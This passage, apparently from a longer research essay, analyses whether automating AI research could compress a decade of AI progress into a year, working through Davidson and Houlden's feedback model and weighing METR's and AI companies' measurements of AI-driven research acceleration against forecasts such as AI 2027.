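They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty", and it is the weakest input in the model. It's hard to say why a better learning algorithm should give a 30-fold gain and not a 3,000-fold gain, or none. They also note that gains this large would be unprecedented. The largest Epoch AI has documented is about 100-fold in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. The comparison is loose, because that figure measures how much less compute developers need to reach an old level of ability, while the limits concern how much more ability the same compute could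 produce.

### One year, worked by hand

The model is simple enough to work through by hand. Davidson and Houlden did not publish the results in this part, which illustrate the model using their median values.

Measured in parallel labour, software now doubles every three months. An eightfold initial speed-up cuts that to 11.4 days. If r is 1.2, the second doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 0.966 times as long as the first, or about 11 days.

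The median distance to the limits is 11 years of total progress, which we need to convert into doublings. In a note, Davidson and Houlden count four doublings for each of those years. But software alone accounts for four doublings a year and is only half of progress, so a year of total progress is worth eight. Their published odds also seem consistent only with eight. At four, even the most distant limit would stop software after 64 doublings, which is eight years of total progress, so the chance of reaching ten would be zero. At eight doublings a year, the median limit is 88 doublings away, and r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling.

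Software doublings get faster for almost five months. By then software has doubled 15 times, r has dropped to 1, and a doubling takes 8.6 days, nearly 11 times today's pace. Doublings then slow to about 17 days each by the end of the year. The total is roughly 35 doublings, compared with four in a normal year.

| r at the start | Doublings in the first year | Years of software progress | Years of total progress |
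|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 35 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 1.7 | 66 | 17 | 8 |

(With the limit 44 doublings away, as the note implies, the median run gives 26 doublings instead of 35.)

Aschenbrenner's decade is ten years of software progress, or 40 doublings, which takes about 15 months at the model's median values. So he is nearly right in a model built by people much more cautious than he is. But if r starts at 0.6, well inside their range, the first year brings only three years of software progress.

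The distance to the limits is uncertain, but that matters less here than it might seem. If r starts at 1.2, moving the limits from 6 to 16 years away raises the first year's total from about 27 doublings to about 41. The distance matters far more for ten years of *total* progress, which takes 80 doublings. To reach that, r would have to start at around 1.5 even if the limits were as far away as their range allows.

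### The odds

Davidson and Houlden got their odds of about 60% for three years and 20% for ten (57% and 18% before rounding) by running the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They also give a 12% chance of compressing ten years into four months, so two thirds of the runs that fit ten years into one year fit them into four months. Usually, either the feedback takes hold and progress becomes extremely fast, or it weakens and the total stays below ten years. The model rarely gives a steady year at twenty times the normal software pace.

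The median scenario in *AI 2027* is near the fast end. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect eight months between the superhuman coder and the superintelligent AI researcher, then five more months until artificial superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert this to ten years of total progress in 13 months, and they give about a 20% chance of anything faster. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

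ASARA will arrive gradually, so Davidson and Houlden also ran a variant in which AI's contribution grows over five years, from a 10% boost to its full value. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 18% to 32%. They think this is because they also changed the inputs. The variant starts further from the limits, and they undo the last correction to r, so its median is 1.7 instead of 1.2. A gradual start alone should lower the chance, because it uses up the easy improvements earlier. The gap between 18% and 32% is a fair indication of how much the answer moves when one or two judgements change.

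All these odds are for a case with no new chips. Forethought has since published a calculator that lets compute keep growing. This follows a point Ryan Greenblatt made, that once AI does the research, more chips mean more and better researchers, so progress speeds up even if the software feedback loop is too weak to accelerate it alone.

### Could it stall early?

The model leaves out the compute ceiling that sceptics expect. Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the process would end within one order of magnitude if the elasticity is as low as manufacturing's 0.7. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that a runaway feedback loop would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but they think research also needs data from experiments.

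If the elasticity is 0.7, a rough calculation supports them. Unlimited labour would then make research about five times faster. If each software doubling makes further progress 2^0.25 times harder, as in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the pace returns to normal after about nine doublings. Those doublings would take about a year and raise training efficiency roughly 25-fold. The first year of automated research would therefore bring a bit more than two years of software progress.

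If Davidson is right that better software also relieves the shortage of experiments, the ceiling rises as software improves and the process lasts longer.

Erdil and Barnett offer two pieces of evidence that compute matters. Among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. And decades of better programming tools have automated much of research without causing a software intelligence explosion. The first point is suggestive, but they acknowledge that it doesn't establish how poorly labour would replace compute. The second is weaker, because automating one part of a job leaves the other parts as bottlenecks, while ASARA by definition automates every part. They conclude that an explosion is unlikely but concede that evidence of this quality can't rule one out.

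Training time is another possible obstacle, since a new frontier model can take months to train, which seems hard to fit with software that doubles every ten days. Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, so that training takes half as long whenever progress becomes twice as fast. At a typical rate of acceleration, the pace then doubles after every six software doublings instead of every five. The odds barely change, at 57% for three years of progress and 19% for ten. One reason is that developers can use longer training runs when progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

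That variant puts no minimum on the length of a training run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such a minimum is likely and would change what kind of growth is possible. In the usual equations, growth above the threshold reaches infinity at a definite date unless something limits it. These equations treat feedback as continuous, but it comes in cycles, as one AI system helps build the next. If the length of a cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the gains per cycle.

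Growth could become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough. If the first cycle takes two years and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years. But if the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up until the cycles can't get any shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

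The time between generations of AI also affects whether the speed-up would cover ten years. If improvements helped research only when a new generation arrived, once every three months, the median example would give about 23 doublings in the first year instead of 35, or just under six years of software progress. This estimate is probably too low, since a company can use many improvements, such as cheaper ways of running a model, without training a new one. But it suggests that long training runs could slow progress more than Davidson and Houlden's variant implies.

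Covering a decade of progress in a year requires an average pace ten times the old one, but the pace doesn't have to keep accelerating. If the initial speed-up is ten instead of eight, and everything else stays at Davidson and Houlden's medians, software doubles 40 times in almost exactly twelve months, even though r drops below 1 after the fifteenth doubling. As Ord points out, if AI made research run ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

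## Do measurements so far show such an acceleration?

In October 2026 Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and had access to the company's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7.

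That multiple is about the same as the one for 2026/27 in Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, and far below the tenfold speedup needed to compress a decade into a year. However, it measures total progress, which includes hardware. If hardware normally accounts for half of progress and is still advancing at its usual pace, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast as usual to raise the total that much.

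METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The figures that companies publish are easier to inspect but harder to convert into a rate of progress.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use AI agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published between the two, proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee it, and how labs allocate compute.

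| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finish unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finish unaided | 13% | 35% |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | over $600 (August 2026) | $2,400 (November report) |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that Claude leads | about 1% (early 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
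| Anthropic | Share of code that AI writes | a few per cent (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |

OpenAI's task figures come closest to measuring research, because they cover jobs that its own researchers gave to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In its September report, which used an AI classifier to judge success, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, although the largest forecast speed-ups come from better choices about what to test.

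The quantity of AI labour is growing very fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases the doubling rate on spending, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users run up costs of $23,000 a day. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. In the situation that Davidson and Houlden modelled, ASARA would supply 900 times the human labour. The comparison is loose, since an agent's workday measures running time rather than work done, but it suggests how far the companies are from that situation.

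Technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the same OpenAI data against the forecasters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this length is about 111 times what OpenAI's agents manage in practice, and in an extrapolation from METR's benchmark it is 33 times.

Part of that gap arises because benchmark tasks have a clear test of success, while researchers sometimes ask for things that are vague or impossible. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. A fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't explain this slower growth, but researchers giving agents messier work as the agents improve might.

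Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision, which Anthropic estimated using ratings from its own models. If this work used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, people would get through the rest 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But if much of it is extra work that nobody would have done before, the share can rise without freeing anyone's time.

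### Why more code is not as much more progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that lines of code per engineer per day were roughly eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September.

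Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that code and the researcher's other work combine in the square-root form that Davidson and Houlden use for labour and compute. Eight times the code would then make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (√8), and with compute fixed, research would go 1.7 times as fast (√2.8). This happens to match the estimate for Anthropic, but it assumes that every new line is as useful as an old one. At 45 times the code, the same formula has research going 2.6 times as fast. Research is unlikely to have sped up by half in a single quarter, so the later lines were probably much less useful.

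This has ordinary explanations. AI tends to write longer code, and people ask it for things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Somebody also has to review the code. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review offset the gains.

The next bottleneck in AI research is experiments. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, though by then it also had more compute. Grendel1209 (2026), in a comment on the forum LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*), notes that in the November charts code per contributor is up about eightfold while experiments per researcher have almost levelled off. The commenter takes this as evidence against METR's estimate, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should give a similar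 boost. It is some evidence, but when compute is limited, good AI help might lead to better experiments rather than more of them, and OpenAI's charts don't measure how much researchers learn from each one.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for what METR saw. Around the middle of 2024, the industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure, began rising about twice as fast. Nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI, which had just introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores accelerated by about the same amount, but not until late 2025.

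Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The second may have come from Anthropic adopting the same technique later. If so, Anthropic's doubling is largely a one-off gain from a new method, and the part due to AI is much smaller than 80%. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but most of it is secret, so outsiders can't use it to rule out this explanation. A further doubling at a company that already trains its models this way would be much harder to explain without AI help.

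### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A speed-up of 1.7 times could be a step towards ten or close to the end of what AI help can do. Cunningham and colleagues work out what would have to be true for the acceleration to sustain itself, with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software improvement)

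The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, counting both people and compute. They assume that software efficiency, staff and experiment compute each triple every year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. For the last term, they find that ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), and assume that the same growth in software efficiency raises ECI equally. The research gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

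Gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more software efficiency, so that point must make research 15% more productive for the next point to arrive as quickly. The product has the same role as r in Davidson and Houlden's model.

The paper estimates the actual gain by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Passing the threshold over that period would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

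The fourfold figure is weak evidence. It comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging such effects. The survey behind the fourfold figure also measures help with the staff's own tasks, and staff are only one input to research. If labour has half the weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is about 4% a point.

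However, 9% is an average over a period that began with almost no benefit. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also write that productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. They cite the same calculation, so this is not independent evidence.

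### How fast does software improve?

The 15% threshold depends on software efficiency tripling each year, which is near the low end of current estimates. The tripling comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers only pre-training, a model's main training run. For all software, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a 3.5-fold gain each year, and the Epoch AI newsletter post estimates about tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates about sixfold by comparing models' benchmark scores.

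The next table shows what each rate would imply if training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year. The last column uses Cunningham and colleagues' calculation with only the rate of software progress changed.

| Estimate | Gain a year | Ten years of software progress | Software's share of progress | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (pre-training, frontier scale) | 2.5× | 4 OOMs | 38% | 18% |
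| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pre-training) | 3× | 4.8 OOMs | 42% | 15% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 5.4 OOMs | 45% | 13% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 7.8 OOMs | 54% | 9% |
| Epoch AI post | 10× | 10 OOMs | 60% | 7% |

If software progress is sixfold a year, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the gain Cunningham and colleagues estimate. At tenfold, the feedback would already be strong enough. Their conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore depends on which estimate of software progress they use. However, research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort had been growing as fast as software, the threshold would be back at 15%.

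Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since supplied evidence for the higher rates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

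This matters because outside researchers measure software progress by taking the growth in capability and subtracting what extra compute would explain. If they think a model used 10^27 operations when it used 10^26, they attribute to compute a tenfold gain that came from software.

Davidson and Houlden assume that hardware and software contribute equally, which fits the middle of the table but not Kaplan's account. If software's share were 80%, compressing ten years of *total* progress into one would take a 12.5-fold speed-up in software instead of a 20-fold one. Aschenbrenner's decade of software progress would still need a tenfold speed-up, but it would be worth eight years of total progress instead of five.

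A faster trend would also reach the effective limits sooner. At half an order of magnitude a year, Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude leaves room for 12 to 32 years of software progress. At one order of magnitude a year, it leaves room for only 6 to 16 years, so software might reach the limits before making a decade's worth of progress.

Kaplan's statement also doesn't show that software would keep improving on fixed hardware. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a company can quickly expand its experiments while keeping its released models the same size. His statement does weaken one version of the compute objection. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result assumes that useful experiments need more compute as frontier training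 runs grow. If Anthropic advanced the frontier without much larger runs, experiments close to frontier size may not have needed more compute.

### How the *AI 2027* forecasts moved

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the scenario, has changed its forecasts several times. In December 2025 it published a new model with smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated, which made the milestones later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was then late 2029. This is the point where a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

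Early results supported the delay. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

By April the forecasts were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The main evidence was METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. New models had continued the fast trend in this measure, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the task length his forecast requires, from three years of a person's work to one, but this was a judgement he made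 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not a measurement.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. They added two other forecasting methods, one based on revenue and the other, their favourite, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The results moved their forecast dates only slightly.

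The forecasts changed much more in November, because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. A speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

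Their own grades don't fit easily with this. They judged that AI was advancing at about three quarters of the scenario's pace in July, but that its effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario by November. Both can be true if *AI 2027* underestimated how much a given level of ability would speed up research. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high, or may include gains from reinforcement learning as if they came from AI, which would remove most of the reason for November's change.
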